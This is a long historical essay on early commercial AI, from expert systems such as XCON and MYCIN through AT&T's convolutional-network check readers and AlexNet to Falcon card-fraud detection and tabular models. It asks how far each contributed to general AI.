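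Besides its rules, XCON had a database of components and a working memory, a list of facts about the current order. On each cycle, the program found every rule whose conditions matched the working memory and carried out one of them. This changed the facts, so different rules matched on the next cycle. If two rules matched and one used all the facts the other did plus more, the program chose the more detailed rule, assuming that it suited the special case. For example, suppose one rule put any module in the first free slots, while another applied only to modules that connect terminals and checked for panel space first. Only the first rule would match a disk controller, but both would match a terminal module, so the program would apply the second rule to it.

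McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that XCON applied an average of 1,056 rules to each of 50 test orders. On average, three different rules could follow any given rule, so the number of possible sequences was enormous. But the rules' conditions were specific enough that the program hardly ever had to undo a step. It did very little searching, and its skill came almost entirely from what people had written into the rules.

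Six DEC experts checked the results of that test in late 1979 and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980. Many at DEC had thought it would soon get at least 90% of orders right, but between May and December DEC's factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott sorts the causes into five roughly equal groups, two of which (errors in the data typed in and confusion by the person reporting) were not the program's fault. The program was therefore at fault in roughly a quarter of orders. The fifty orders in the test had been too small a sample of the combinations customers could ask for.

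### The cost of keeping XCON up to date

The number of rules grew quickly, except for one drop when McDermott's team rewrote the program. The figures in the table come from McDermott, Polit's *R1 And Beyond* and Wright (1993).

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A prototype that handled simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had corrected its plans for harder orders |
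| June 1980 | 500 | A rewrite had removed duplicated and unnecessary rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | It had new abilities and fixes for reported faults |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | It covered all VAX-11 systems made in the United States |
| Late 1980s | About 6,000 | DEC was still adding rules and changing old ones |

The first two rows show where the work lay. The basic task took 250 rules, and the special cases took another 500.

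Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, says XCON configured almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year. Time gives no calculation for the savings, and it is unclear whether the figure allows for the considerable cost of upkeep. McDermott needed less than one person-year to make the program good enough for regular use, but DEC then set up a group of 12 people to run and extend it. Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

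DEC estimated that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year, according to Wright. If the rules changed in the same proportion, a program with 6,000 of them would need 2,400 to 3,000 changes a year, or about ten every working day. For a new disk drive, someone had to add a database entry and find out which existing rules would handle the drive wrongly. Because the program gave priority to more detailed rules, a rule added for the new drive might also override an older rule that had been giving the right answer.

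The maintenance group could not refit XCON to new data the way a bank refits a loan-scoring model, because nobody knew how to make such a program learn its own rules. DEC eventually designed a new rule language, RIME, largely to make XCON easier to change.

### Credit decisions at American Express

American Express started its first expert system, K:Base, in 1984 to get the best exchange rates on international transfers, but later abandoned it because the project was too broad and poorly defined. *AI at AmEx*, a column in Dr. Dobb's, describes this failure and contrasts K:Base with the company's next system, the Authorizer's Assistant, which had a much narrower job.

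The company's main computer system approved most card purchases automatically and referred the doubtful ones to employees called authorizers. The Authorizer's Assistant assessed these referrals using rules based on the reasoning of experienced credit staff. It settled some itself and passed the rest to an authorizer with a recommendation. A Computerworld article quoted by the blogger jjwiseman (2003) says the first prototype had 520 rules and took almost six months to build. According to Dr. Dobb's, the finished system did the work of 700 authorizers and saved tens of millions of dollars.

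The system was also still in use in 2001, when the manager in charge told Hernandez (2001, *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*) that it had run around the clock since 1988 and kept its original rules. By then the core program had more than 3,000 rules. The president of MindBox, the company that built it, said that five people maintained it, although he had an interest in making upkeep sound cheap. A likely reason for the contrast with XCON is that the principles of sound credit decisions change more slowly than a computer maker's catalogue.

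In 1991 American Express added a second system, the Credit Assistant, which combined statistical models with rules. The models picked out risky accounts, and the rules recommended an action for each, such as telephoning the customer, sending a letter or cancelling the card. The rules also took account of differences between states' debt collection laws. Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson (1992), in *The Credit Assistant*, report that analysts had previously needed an average of 22 computer transactions to resolve a case, and that one transaction could now gather the data and give advice.

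### MYCIN and INTERNIST-1

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, an expert system that recommended drugs for blood infections and later for meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the microbe. It received the most careful test of any expert system, and is one of the clearest examples of a system that performed well but never entered routine use in hospitals.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose the cases. For each one, the researchers collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient actually received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription without knowing who had written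 which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable microbe, whereas two of the five specialists each failed to do so once. This is good evidence that the program was as competent as specialists at this task, but weaker evidence that it was better, because it received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50. With only ten cases, a different choice of patients could have reversed the order. The judges also disagreed with one another a good deal, so nobody could have come close to 100%.

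Yet *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* acknowledges that no hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. Its developers had tried to make it convenient. It could explain its reasoning, correct obvious spelling mistakes and recognise an answer from its first few letters. But doctors still had to enter a patient's details to get advice on just one class of illness. Yu and colleagues had left open what the program would cost, who would be legally responsible and whether practising doctors would accept it. Their test compared prescriptions written from case summaries, so it could not show that patients would recover sooner.

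INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was more ambitious, covering diagnosis across internal medicine. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* lists a successor, CADUCEUS, in the mid-1980s. Programs that compared a patient's symptoms with stored descriptions of diseases had trouble following an illness as it developed, or recognising that one disease had changed the signs of another. Scientific American reports that neither INTERNIST nor MYCIN transformed medical care. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's principal developer, blamed much of the disappointment on unrealistic expectations.

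### The end of the boom

In the late 1980s large companies still expected their use of expert systems to grow rapidly. Time reports that IBM had 50 and expected the number to double every year for the next few years, while the chemical company Du Pont had 200 and planned to have 2,000 by 1990. At a 1984 conference panel, recorded in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale (not XCON's developer) had already described a deep unease among people who had been in the field for more than a few years. They feared that commercial expectations had risen too high.

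Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that the market for expert systems was about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted. Many suppliers failed or reorganised completely, and major companies reduced or ended their commitment.

Gill also followed up early commercial systems to find out why so many had short lives. He found that often users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, the company's priorities had changed, or the move from development to maintenance had gone badly. He classes these as managerial problems, and found that neither technical performance nor economics accounted for the short lives. XCON suggests, however, that the move to maintenance is partly a technical problem. Even a well-run company will struggle to maintain a program when half of its knowledge goes out of date each year and only specially trained staff can safely change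 it.

### Brittleness and Cyc

Expert systems were also brittle. They worked well in the situations their developers had foreseen and failed abruptly in others. The first version of XCON, for example, placed a computer's cabinets in a straight line, as if every room were endlessly long, so it could not calculate how long some of the cables had to be. A person doing the job would know without being told that rooms have walls and that a cabinet shouldn't block a door. XCON lacked this knowledge, and two people spent about three months adding roughly 100 rules for floor plans. These rules covered only floor plans, so other gaps in its knowledge remained.

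In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that experts take for granted. His staff entered statements in formal logic, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Lenat intended any expert system to be able to draw on this shared store, instead of failing, when a problem fell outside its own subject. He also expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to extract the rest from ordinary text automatically.

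Cyc was a direct attempt to get from expert systems to general AI. Cycorp took over the project in the 1990s, and Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023. By then its staff had written millions of statements and the company had sold the system for some specialised uses, but Cyc had not learned the rest of what it needed to know by reading. Language models later acquired much of the same everyday knowledge from text, without using Cyc's rules. Lenat had identified a real obstacle, the lack of common sense that Mitchell later stressed in her criticism of first-step thinking. But his remedy had the same weakness as XCON, because people had to supply the knowledge one statement at a time.

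### What passed into later AI

The best evidence that expert systems made a lasting technical contribution is business-rule software, which lets a company keep its policies as a separate list of rules instead of writing them into program code. A lender might use it to check that each applicant is an adult and that the loan is within the legal limit.

This software descends partly from XCON. Charles Forgy, the main designer of XCON's rule language, OPS, devised Rete, a method for finding the rules whose conditions are met. Rete stores partial matches and updates only those affected by the latest change, whereas a simple program would retest every condition of every rule on each cycle. McDermott reported in 1980 that, as a result, the time per cycle hardly depended on the number of rules. Later business-rule engines, including the open-source program Drools, used versions of Rete. Hernandez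 presents the Authorizer's Assistant as a business-rules success and quotes MindBox's president as saying that expert systems "went undercover". In *Business Rules*, Stucky, who had been in charge of business-rule strategy at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, also treats the newer software as a return to expert systems.

However, this links two kinds of narrow software. A company may use business rules to check what a general model produces, but developers don't need them to build the model. Rete also came from university research funded by the US Defense Department, so DEC was an early user of the idea, not its source. General models would very probably have arrived at the same time even if no company had ever bought an expert system.

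MYCIN's evaluation may have had a more modest influence, on how AI models are tested rather than how they are built. Yu and colleagues suggested that their method could be used to assess other programs in fields where experts disagree about the right answer, and researchers now compare language models with doctors in similar blind tests. But medicine already used blind assessment, so the newer tests may not derive from MYCIN's.

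The hardware had even less lasting influence. Several companies sold Lisp machines, which were computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language used in much AI research. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) praise these machines' large displays and window systems, which let developers work out what a program should do while writing it. SUMEX-AIM, a computing centre for medical AI research, moved to Lisp workstations after finding that DEC's VAX computers ran Lisp poorly.

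Businesses mostly chose ordinary computers. A survey by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins for a British government research programme supported an earlier finding that specialised workstations had made very little impact on British companies, which preferred software for personal computers. American Express moved the Authorizer's Assistant from a Lisp machine to an ordinary IBM workstation. DEC had a practical reason to stop using Lisp for XCON. The system took about 15 minutes of processor time per order on a VAX, and tests suggested that a version in another language would take about a minute and a half. Since customers could run their rules on standard computers, they had little reason to keep paying for special ones. The processors that laboratories now use to train general models did not descend from Lisp machines. The software suppliers also did not build up fortunes that could later pay for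 AI research. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, IntelliCorp, one of the best-known suppliers, switched from expert systems to general programming tools.

An adoption link is more plausible, at least within one company. After the Authorizer's Assistant succeeded, American Express studied why and used the results to plan further systems. Dr. Dobb's also describes an internal technology fund that expected about half of its projects to fail and led the company to its first research into neural networks. The company therefore carried its habit of paying for AI experiments from hand-written rules to machine learning. But that step took less than a decade and ended in another narrow technology, and it doesn't show that the habit still helped 30 years later, when general models became available. Gill found that companies often lost the developers of their expert systems, which suggests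 that in many places the experience disappeared much sooner. DEC had invested heavily in such people, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, but Compaq bought the company in 1998, long before general models existed.

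## Bank check readers and the origins of deep learning

The check readers that banks began to install in the mid-1990s have a much clearer technical link to modern AI than expert systems do. Their main component was a convolutional neural network, which learned from examples to recognise characters. In 2012 a far larger network of the same kind set off the boom in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed the check readers, and NCR, which AT&T then owned, sold them to banks. At the time, other companies were selling banks neural networks that screened card payments for fraud.

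### How a convolutional network reads a digit

A scanned digit is a grid of numbers, each giving the darkness of one pixel. In older character readers, engineers chose by hand which features of the image to use, and only the last stage, which turned those features into an answer, learned from data. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes choosing the features as most of the work, and engineers had to do it again for every new problem.

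A convolutional network learns its own features. It does this with filters, which are small grids of weights that the program slides across the image. At each position, the program multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the results. Here is a filter of four weights and a tiny image of the left edge of a thick pen stroke, where 1 is ink and 0 is paper:

```
Image            Filter       Result
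0 0 1 1 1        -1  1        0 2 0 0
0 0 1 1 1        -1  1        0 2 0 0
0 0 1 1 1
```

When the filter covers the second and third columns, the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. One step further right, all four pixels are ink and the sum is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The sum is therefore high only where paper is on the left and ink is on the right. The network uses the same four weights at all eight positions. Without this weight sharing, it would need 32 weights and would have to learn to detect an edge separately at each position.

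The next step, pooling, makes the result coarser. LeCun's network averaged each two-by-two block of numbers, which here leaves 1 and 0. If the stroke began one pixel further left, both 2s would move to the first column, but the averages would still be 1 and 0. A shift to the right would change the averages, so pooling reduces the network's sensitivity to position but doesn't eliminate it.

A second layer slides new filters over the pooled results of the first and can respond to combinations of features. For example, a roughly horizontal line that starts at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and a roughly vertical line that ends near the bottom make a seven, even if their exact positions vary from one seven to the next.

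LeNet-5, the version in the 1998 paper, takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Its first layer has six filters, each with 5 by 5 weights and an added constant, so its more than 122,000 connections share 156 parameters. Pooling follows, then a second set of filters and a second round of pooling, and the last layers combine the results into a score for each digit. The network has about 60,000 parameters in total.

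Training starts from random weights and corrects them using backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Suppose a network has only two weights, one after the other. It multiplies an input of 1 by 0.5, then multiplies the result by 0.4, so its output is 0.2 when the right answer is 1. If the error is half the squared difference, it is 0.32.

The output is 0.8 too low, so backpropagation starts with −0.8 and works backwards. The second weight multiplied a value of 0.5, so the slope of the error for that weight is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. The first weight affects the output through the second weight, so its slope is −0.8 times the second weight, 0.4, times the input, 1, which gives −0.32. A negative slope means raising the weight lowers the error. If the program raises each weight by half the size of its slope, the weights become 0.66 and 0.6, the output rises to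 about 0.40 and the error falls to 0.18. For a shared filter, the program adds up each weight's slopes from every position before changing that weight.

LeCun's team tested LeNet-5 on digits that the US standards agency NIST had collected from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The team mixed digits from both groups into a new dataset, MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the test digits, or 0.8% after the team added 540,000 distorted copies to the training images. A simple linear model misread 12%, and an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 300 units misread 4.7%.

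The lead over the best rival was much smaller. A modified support vector machine, which separates categories by the widest possible margin, also reached 0.8%, although it needed far more arithmetic per digit. One of that method's inventors, Vladimir Vapnik, worked in the AT&T department that LeCun headed. A researcher in 1998 could reasonably have seen no special future for neural networks in these results.

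### From single digits to a whole amount

To read a check, a program also has to find the amount among the date, the check number and other figures, and decide where one character ends and the next begins. Handwritten digits are hard to separate without knowing what they are, which is itself hard to tell until they are separated.

The AT&T system put off deciding where one character ended and the next began. It cut each likely line of figures into small pieces of ink and kept every plausible way of joining neighbouring pieces. LeNet-5 then gave each candidate character a penalty, which was low for a good match. The program added up the penalties for each possible reading and chose the reading with the lowest total.

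Suppose a customer writes 40 and makes the 4 from two strokes that don't touch, so that the program finds three pieces of ink. With invented penalties, the choice might look like this:

| How the program joins the pieces | Reading | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two together, third alone | 40 | 0.3 + 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All three separate | 610 | 2.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 3.3 |
| First alone, last two together | 60 | 2.9 + 4.1 | 7.0 |

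The first stroke alone might look more like an L than a 6, but the rules for valid amounts excluded letters. LeNet-5 could also classify a fragment as rubbish, which penalized bad cuts. LeCun and colleagues called the design a graph transformer network because each stage turned one graph of possibilities into another. The name has no connection with the transformer in language models.

Only part of this system learned from data. *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition* (Bottou and Le Cun, 2005) reports that the engineers reused an earlier, hand-tuned reader's stages for finding the amount and cutting up the ink. They trained the network on 500,000 images of characters and then on characters cut from checks. They had only a few thousand whole checks, so they used these to adjust only the network's last layer and the weight given to the rules.

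The reader could also send a check to a human operator instead of giving an answer. Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it read half of all checks with an error rate below 1%. On 646 machine-printed business checks, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and sent 17% to an operator. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly and also misread 1%. The test did not include personal checks, whose handwriting is much harder to read. LeCun later said the system read about half of all checks, printed and handwritten together.

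According to the 1998 paper, banks across the United States had used the system since June 1996. The paper gives the volume as millions of checks per month in one place and millions per day in others. Bottou's *graph transducer networks explained* gives about a billion checks a year for more than a decade, or roughly 4 million per working day. LeCun claims in *Biographical Sketch* that the system read 10–20% of all US checks in the early 2000s, a figure that Fortune (2025) repeats. That is hard to reconcile with Bottou's number, because a 2001 estimate equates 10% with 20 million checks a day, or about 5 billion over 250 working days. The estimates come from the system's developers, not from NCR or the banks, but even the lower ones imply that the product was heavily used.

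### The break-up of AT&T

AT&T split into three companies in 1996, the year the readers went into US banks. LeCun described the consequences in a Twitter thread, which flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs* reproduces to criticise him. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers went to the equipment maker Lucent, and the product group went to NCR. AT&T's lawyers gave NCR the patents on convolutional networks because NCR was selling the product, but LeCun says nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was. AI Archaeology's *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in 1989 That Described Weight Sharing* supports part of this account, because the current owners listed for that patent are AT&T and NCR Voyix, as NCR is now called.

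LeCun stopped working on machine learning and, with Bottou, developed a way to compress scanned documents for the web. They also wrote up their work from the early 1990s in a 1998 paper that is now the standard reference for convolutional networks. LeCun, its main author, had already left the subject when it came out. He returned to machine learning in 2002, when he and most of his department left AT&T, and hoped that NCR would not realise it owned the patents, which expired in 2007.

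Neural networks had meanwhile gone out of fashion again. Geoffrey Hinton, in whose Toronto group LeCun had worked, told Communications of the ACM that in the 1980s people were "very suspicious of the idea you could just learn from the data". During the 1990s and 2000s, researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title reduced its chance of acceptance at NIPS, a conference founded largely for research on them. As late as the early 2010s, when banks' machines had been using a neural network to read checks for about fifteen years, the leading conference on computer vision rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

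### AlexNet

Computer vision researchers changed their minds because of a contest. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started at Princeton University. Paid online workers did most of the labelling. From 2010 its organisers held an annual competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network that became known as AlexNet.

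The contest counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a program's five best guesses. On this measure the Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The table compares AlexNet with the network from the 1998 paper.

| | LeNet-5 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Input | 32 × 32 pixels, grey | 224 × 224 pixels, colour |
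| Categories | 10 digits | 1,000 kinds of object |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Hardware | One 200 MHz processor | Two graphics chips |
| Training time | 2 to 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

AlexNet had a thousand times as many parameters, yet it took only about twice as long to train because it ran on graphics chips. These were Nvidia GTX 580s, which were sold to computer gamers for about $500 each. Such chips do many simple calculations at once, which suits a convolutional network because it consists mostly of simple calculations that don't depend on one another.

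The number of training images grew less than the table suggests. The network in the bank product was trained on 500,000 characters, and ImageNet supplied slightly more than twice as many images. But each photograph gave AlexNet about 150,000 input values, compared with about a thousand per character for LeNet-5, and photographs of a thousand kinds of object vary far more than handwriting does.

The Toronto team also had ideas of its own. AlexNet's units output zero for a negative sum and left a positive sum unchanged, which made training faster. Dropout randomly switched off units during training so that the network couldn't rely too heavily on any of them. But the convolutional design was essential. Removing any one of AlexNet's five layers of filters made the results worse, although none held more than 1% of the parameters.

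### How much came from the bank product

AlexNet took its basic design from LeCun's work: filters with shared weights, pooling, and backpropagation through every layer. Nearly all of these ideas are older than the check reader. According to LeCun and colleagues, the idea of connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image goes back to the perceptron, a neural network of the early 1960s. They trace the alternation of filtering and pooling to the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima developed in Japan in 1979 without backpropagation. They also credit earlier work, including Fukushima's, with the idea of sharing weights.

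Backpropagation came mainly from universities. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Hinton moved between four research institutions, including a branch of Britain's Medical Research Council, in the decade before he and two former colleagues published their influential 1986 paper on the method. LeCun had proposed an early form of it in his doctoral work in Paris. He joined Bell Laboratories in 1988, when AT&T did not yet own NCR, and his first large set of handwriting there came from the government. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* says the US Postal Service supplied 9,298 scanned zip codes in 1989, and the team trained a network on 7,291 of them.

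Others dispute even this version of the history. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber accuses LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of failing to credit their predecessors, including Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published a learning method for deep networks in 1965. Schmidhuber has a stake in the dispute, but the dates he gives make it harder to treat any one company's product as the origin of deep learning. He also describes the three as funded by CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that receives public money and that paid for neural network research when companies had little interest in it.

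Most of what the bank product added was specific to banks. AlexNet did not use the rules about valid amounts or the procedure for splitting ink into characters, and the Toronto team did not start from LeNet-5's trained weights. MNIST was more useful to later researchers, who tested new methods on it for decades, but it came from the check-reading team's research on handwriting and contained no checks.

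Those who give the product more credit can point out that outside firms tested it in 1995 and found it better than other commercial readers, and that banks then relied on it for years with real money at stake. A laboratory test on tidy digits could not have shown as much. Commercial demand also helped the research directly. LeCun and colleagues say that large databases existed for handwriting because it had "a large market and wide interest", and that these databases let designers rely on data instead of hand-made features. They concluded that systems would learn more and improve as data grew and computers became faster, which is what happened with AlexNet.

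The events after 1996 make it hard to argue that the product also preserved the method. The product showed banks that a convolutional network could read checks, but it didn't persuade other researchers to use such networks. It even hindered LeCun's research, because NCR received the patents as a result of the product's sales, and he then felt unable to work on his own invention. NCR's machines kept running the network, but there is no sign that NCR developed it into anything else. The method survived in published papers and in the work of a small number of researchers, most of whom were at universities by the time it succeeded.

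If NCR had never sold a check reader, AlexNet would probably still have appeared in about 2012. LeCun's team had published its first convolutional networks by 1990, and Hinton knew the work well. The date depended much more on ImageNet and graphics chips, neither of which had anything to do with banks.

The result would be less clear if there had been no commercial demand for reading handwriting by machine. Post offices and banks gave AT&T a reason to fund this research, and without them it might have taken several more years for anyone to combine Fukushima's layers with backpropagation. But researchers were already using shared weights in speech networks, and the method lacked enough data and computing power for more than a decade afterward, so a delay in the 1990s might not have postponed its eventual success.

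AlexNet is less closely connected to general models than to LeNet-5. Language models use attention where these networks use convolution, but they do depend on backpropagation and on training large networks on graphics chips, and AlexNet persuaded many people that this approach was worth investing in. Facebook hired LeCun to direct its AI research in late 2013, Sutskever helped to found OpenAI two years later, and AlexNet's result also influenced Liang Wenfeng, who later founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The check reader is connected to general models mainly through the 1980s research it shares with AlexNet, which could have been built without the bank product.

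## Card fraud detection, from early neural networks to models trained on billions of payments

Card issuers started using neural networks about four years before AT&T's check reader went into American banks. HNC Software of San Diego launched its fraud detector Falcon in 1992, and later versions still screen payments on billions of cards. If running a learning system commercially for decades tends to produce broader AI, Falcon should be one of the clearest examples.

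HNC began in 1986 with neural network research for the government, according to American Banker's 1993 article *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. HNC's president said the company had used Falcon's networks to find tanks hidden among boulders and trees before applying them to card fraud. TechNewsWorld's *Neural-Network Technology Moves into the Mainstream* credits the early research to both DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and HNC, which Robert Hecht-Nielsen founded.

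### How Falcon scored a payment

Before neural networks, issuers relied on simple rules. Mellon Bank's computer flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, even if the customer was on holiday. Changing the limits in such a rule to catch more fraud also raises more false alarms. The patent *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues) gives a hypothetical example in which one setting catches 20% of frauds but raises 200 false alarms for each. A stricter setting cuts the false alarms to 20 for each but catches only 8% of frauds. HNC applied for the patent in September 1992, so the system it describes is probably close to the first Falcon.

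For each payment, the system started with the amount, the time, the type of merchant, the merchant's ZIP code and the card's available credit. It combined these with the account's last seven days of transactions and a profile summarizing the customer's habits over the past six months. From these it calculated inputs such as the number of purchases in each type of shop that day, the usual gap between purchases and the number of out-of-state purchases.

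The profile consisted largely of moving averages, which the program updated like this:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × latest value

For an account with at least six months of history, α was 1/6. Suppose a customer usually spends $600 a month and then spends $1,800. The new average is (5/6 × 600) + (1/6 × 1,800) = $800, so one expensive month shifts the profile without replacing it. The program needed to store only one number for each habit, so it could score a payment without rereading months of transactions.

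A neural network then turned the inputs into a fraud score. HNC trained it by backpropagation, the method LeCun's team used for the check reader, and the inventors cite the same 1986 paper on the method by Hinton and his colleagues. The network could learn that a large purchase and an unfamiliar city are much more suspicious together than separately, without an analyst specifying the combination. The system could also list the inputs that contributed most to a score. An issuer chose a cut-off and refused payments that scored above it. In a slower version, the issuer let those payments through and blocked the account afterwards.

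Colonial National Bank, an early Falcon customer, told American Banker that the system had cut its losses by as much as half on counterfeit cards and cards that never reached the customer. The most detailed figures in the article are for a rival product from Nestor, which Mellon had installed seven months earlier. Mellon's investigators had been making about 150 calls a day to find one fraud a week, or roughly 1,050 calls per fraud. With Nestor's network, they made about 120 calls a day and found four frauds a day, or 30 calls per fraud. The improvement was so large partly because the old rules were poor. The banks supplied these before-and-after figures themselves, and changes in the amount of fraud could account for part of the difference.

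### Thirty years in use

Falcon was trained on data pooled from competing banks, an advantage no single bank could match. According to Machine Learning Times, a small group of banks alarmed by rising fraud combined their records under HNC's leadership so that it could train better models. In 1993 Falcon covered close to 25 million accounts at nine clients. By 2001 HNC's products were helping to screen 85% of US credit card transactions, according to CU Times' *major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001). Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, bought HNC in 2002 and later renamed itself FICO. FICO claims in *Fraud Prevention* that Falcon now protects more than 4 billion cards and that over 10,000 institutions contribute data.

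The product also gained new uses. Banking Day's *AI-Driven Defence* dates the version for debit cards to 1995 and a model for online purchases to 1999. HNC introduced a version to detect money laundering in September 2001, and insideARM describes a later system at HSBC that added profiles of millions of merchants to those of cardholders. But every version still looked for suspicious activity in a record of transactions.

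Little, if anything, in general AI seems to have come from this work. HNC's network used weight decay, which penalises large weights during training so that the network keeps only the connections it needs. Developers of language models also use a form of weight decay, but HNC had adapted the idea from published research. Moving averages are much older than Falcon. The lists of reasons are more likely to have been new, and FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* presents them as an early form of explainable AI. They help a fraud analyst because each input has a plain meaning, such as the number of purchases out of state. The numbers inside a language model have no such labels, so researchers have had to develop other methods to interpret them.

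Falcon showed that a neural network could do valuable work on an enormous scale, but its success seems to have changed no more AI researchers' minds than the check reader's did. Neural networks fell out of fashion in research during the same years that Falcon was screening much of America's card spending.

### Why fraud detectors stayed narrow

Fraud is rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 80% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. In a million payments it would catch 800 frauds and flag 9,990 honest payments, so only about 7% of its alarms would be right.

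The rarity of fraud also complicates training. Gopinathan and colleagues found that a network learned best from about ten normal accounts for every account with fraud. But a network trained on this mixture overestimates the risk in ordinary use. If only one account in 1,000 has fraud, a score of 50% corresponds to a risk of about 1%.

Banks also find out late which payments were fraudulent, sometimes only when a customer reads the monthly statement and disputes a charge. Until then their records show an honest payment, so the newest data, which should be the most useful against new tricks, contain the most mistakes. Criminals also change their methods when a detector starts to stop them. HNC designed its system to track its catch rate and false alarms, and either to alert the issuer that the model needed rebuilding or to start rebuilding it automatically.

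*Beyond IID* (2026), a paper on testing models for tables, uses card fraud to show how easily a test can miss this problem. An analyst looking for fraud among past payments can train a model on a random sample of them and test it on the rest. To stop fraud on new payments, the analyst has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones. With random sampling, a trick that criminals invented in June would appear in both the training data and the test data, so the model would seem able to catch a trick that it would not yet have seen in real use.

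The detector also has to be fast, because it produces its score while the customer waits. For the fastest version of its system, HNC put everything about a customer into a single record to save time on database look-ups.

In the United States, lenders also have to explain refusals, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons. These are easy to find with the three-column loan model. The refused applicant C has a z that is 2.6 higher than applicant A's, of which 1.6 comes from late payments, 0.6 from debt and 0.4 from less time in the job, so the lender can name late payments as the main reason. With boosted trees, the effect of a late payment depends on the applicant's other details. Software can estimate each input's share, but different ways of dividing up the joint effects give different answers. This difficulty is probably one reason many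 lenders kept logistic regression long after fraud departments had adopted neural networks.

These pressures explain why companies put their effort into profiles, sampling and lists of reasons, which are of limited use elsewhere. They don't fully explain why fraud detectors stayed narrow, since a team could have dealt with every one of these pressures and still had a system that could only detect fraud. The larger reason is what the models learned from, because a network gets better at predicting fraud by learning about fraud. Issuers were also paying for lower losses, not for a system with broader abilities. Voss's claim that paying customers keep AI products narrow fits this business very well.

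### Trees against neural networks

Falcon used a neural network from the start, but gradient-boosted trees became the usual choice for business tables. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 tables from different fields. The researchers limited the training data to 10,000 rows and tried about 400 combinations of settings for each method on each table. Trees outperformed the neural networks, including two transformers, however much tuning the researchers allowed.

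Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the tables to find out why. When they smoothed out sudden changes in the pattern to be learned, the trees lost much of their accuracy and the networks lost little, which suggests the networks had been missing those changes. For example, fraud might jump at purchases just under the amount that requires a PIN. A tree can split the data at exactly that amount, while a neural network tends to fit a gradual change.

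Useless columns also hurt neural networks more than they hurt trees. A tree splits the data on one column at a time and can ignore the rest. An ordinary network would learn about as well if someone replaced age and income with mixtures of the two, which makes it harder for the network to separate the useful columns from the useless ones.

The study is more informative about tabular data in general than about fraud. The researchers gave each category half of the examples and excluded streaming data, which removed two of the main difficulties of fraud detection.

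In January 2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a transformer that outperformed tree-based models on small tables. It was trained on about 100 million tables generated by a program. For each table, the program draws a random diagram of causes and effects and feeds random numbers into it. Each variable affects others through a randomly chosen formula, which may be a small neural network or a decision tree. The program then picks some of the variables as columns and another as the outcome, and hides the outcome in some rows. By training to fill in the hidden outcomes, the transformer learns a general procedure for making predictions from a table.

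When TabPFN receives a real table, each cell exchanges information with the others in its row and then with the others in its column. The model then fills in the missing outcomes in one pass, without refitting. The developers designed it for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

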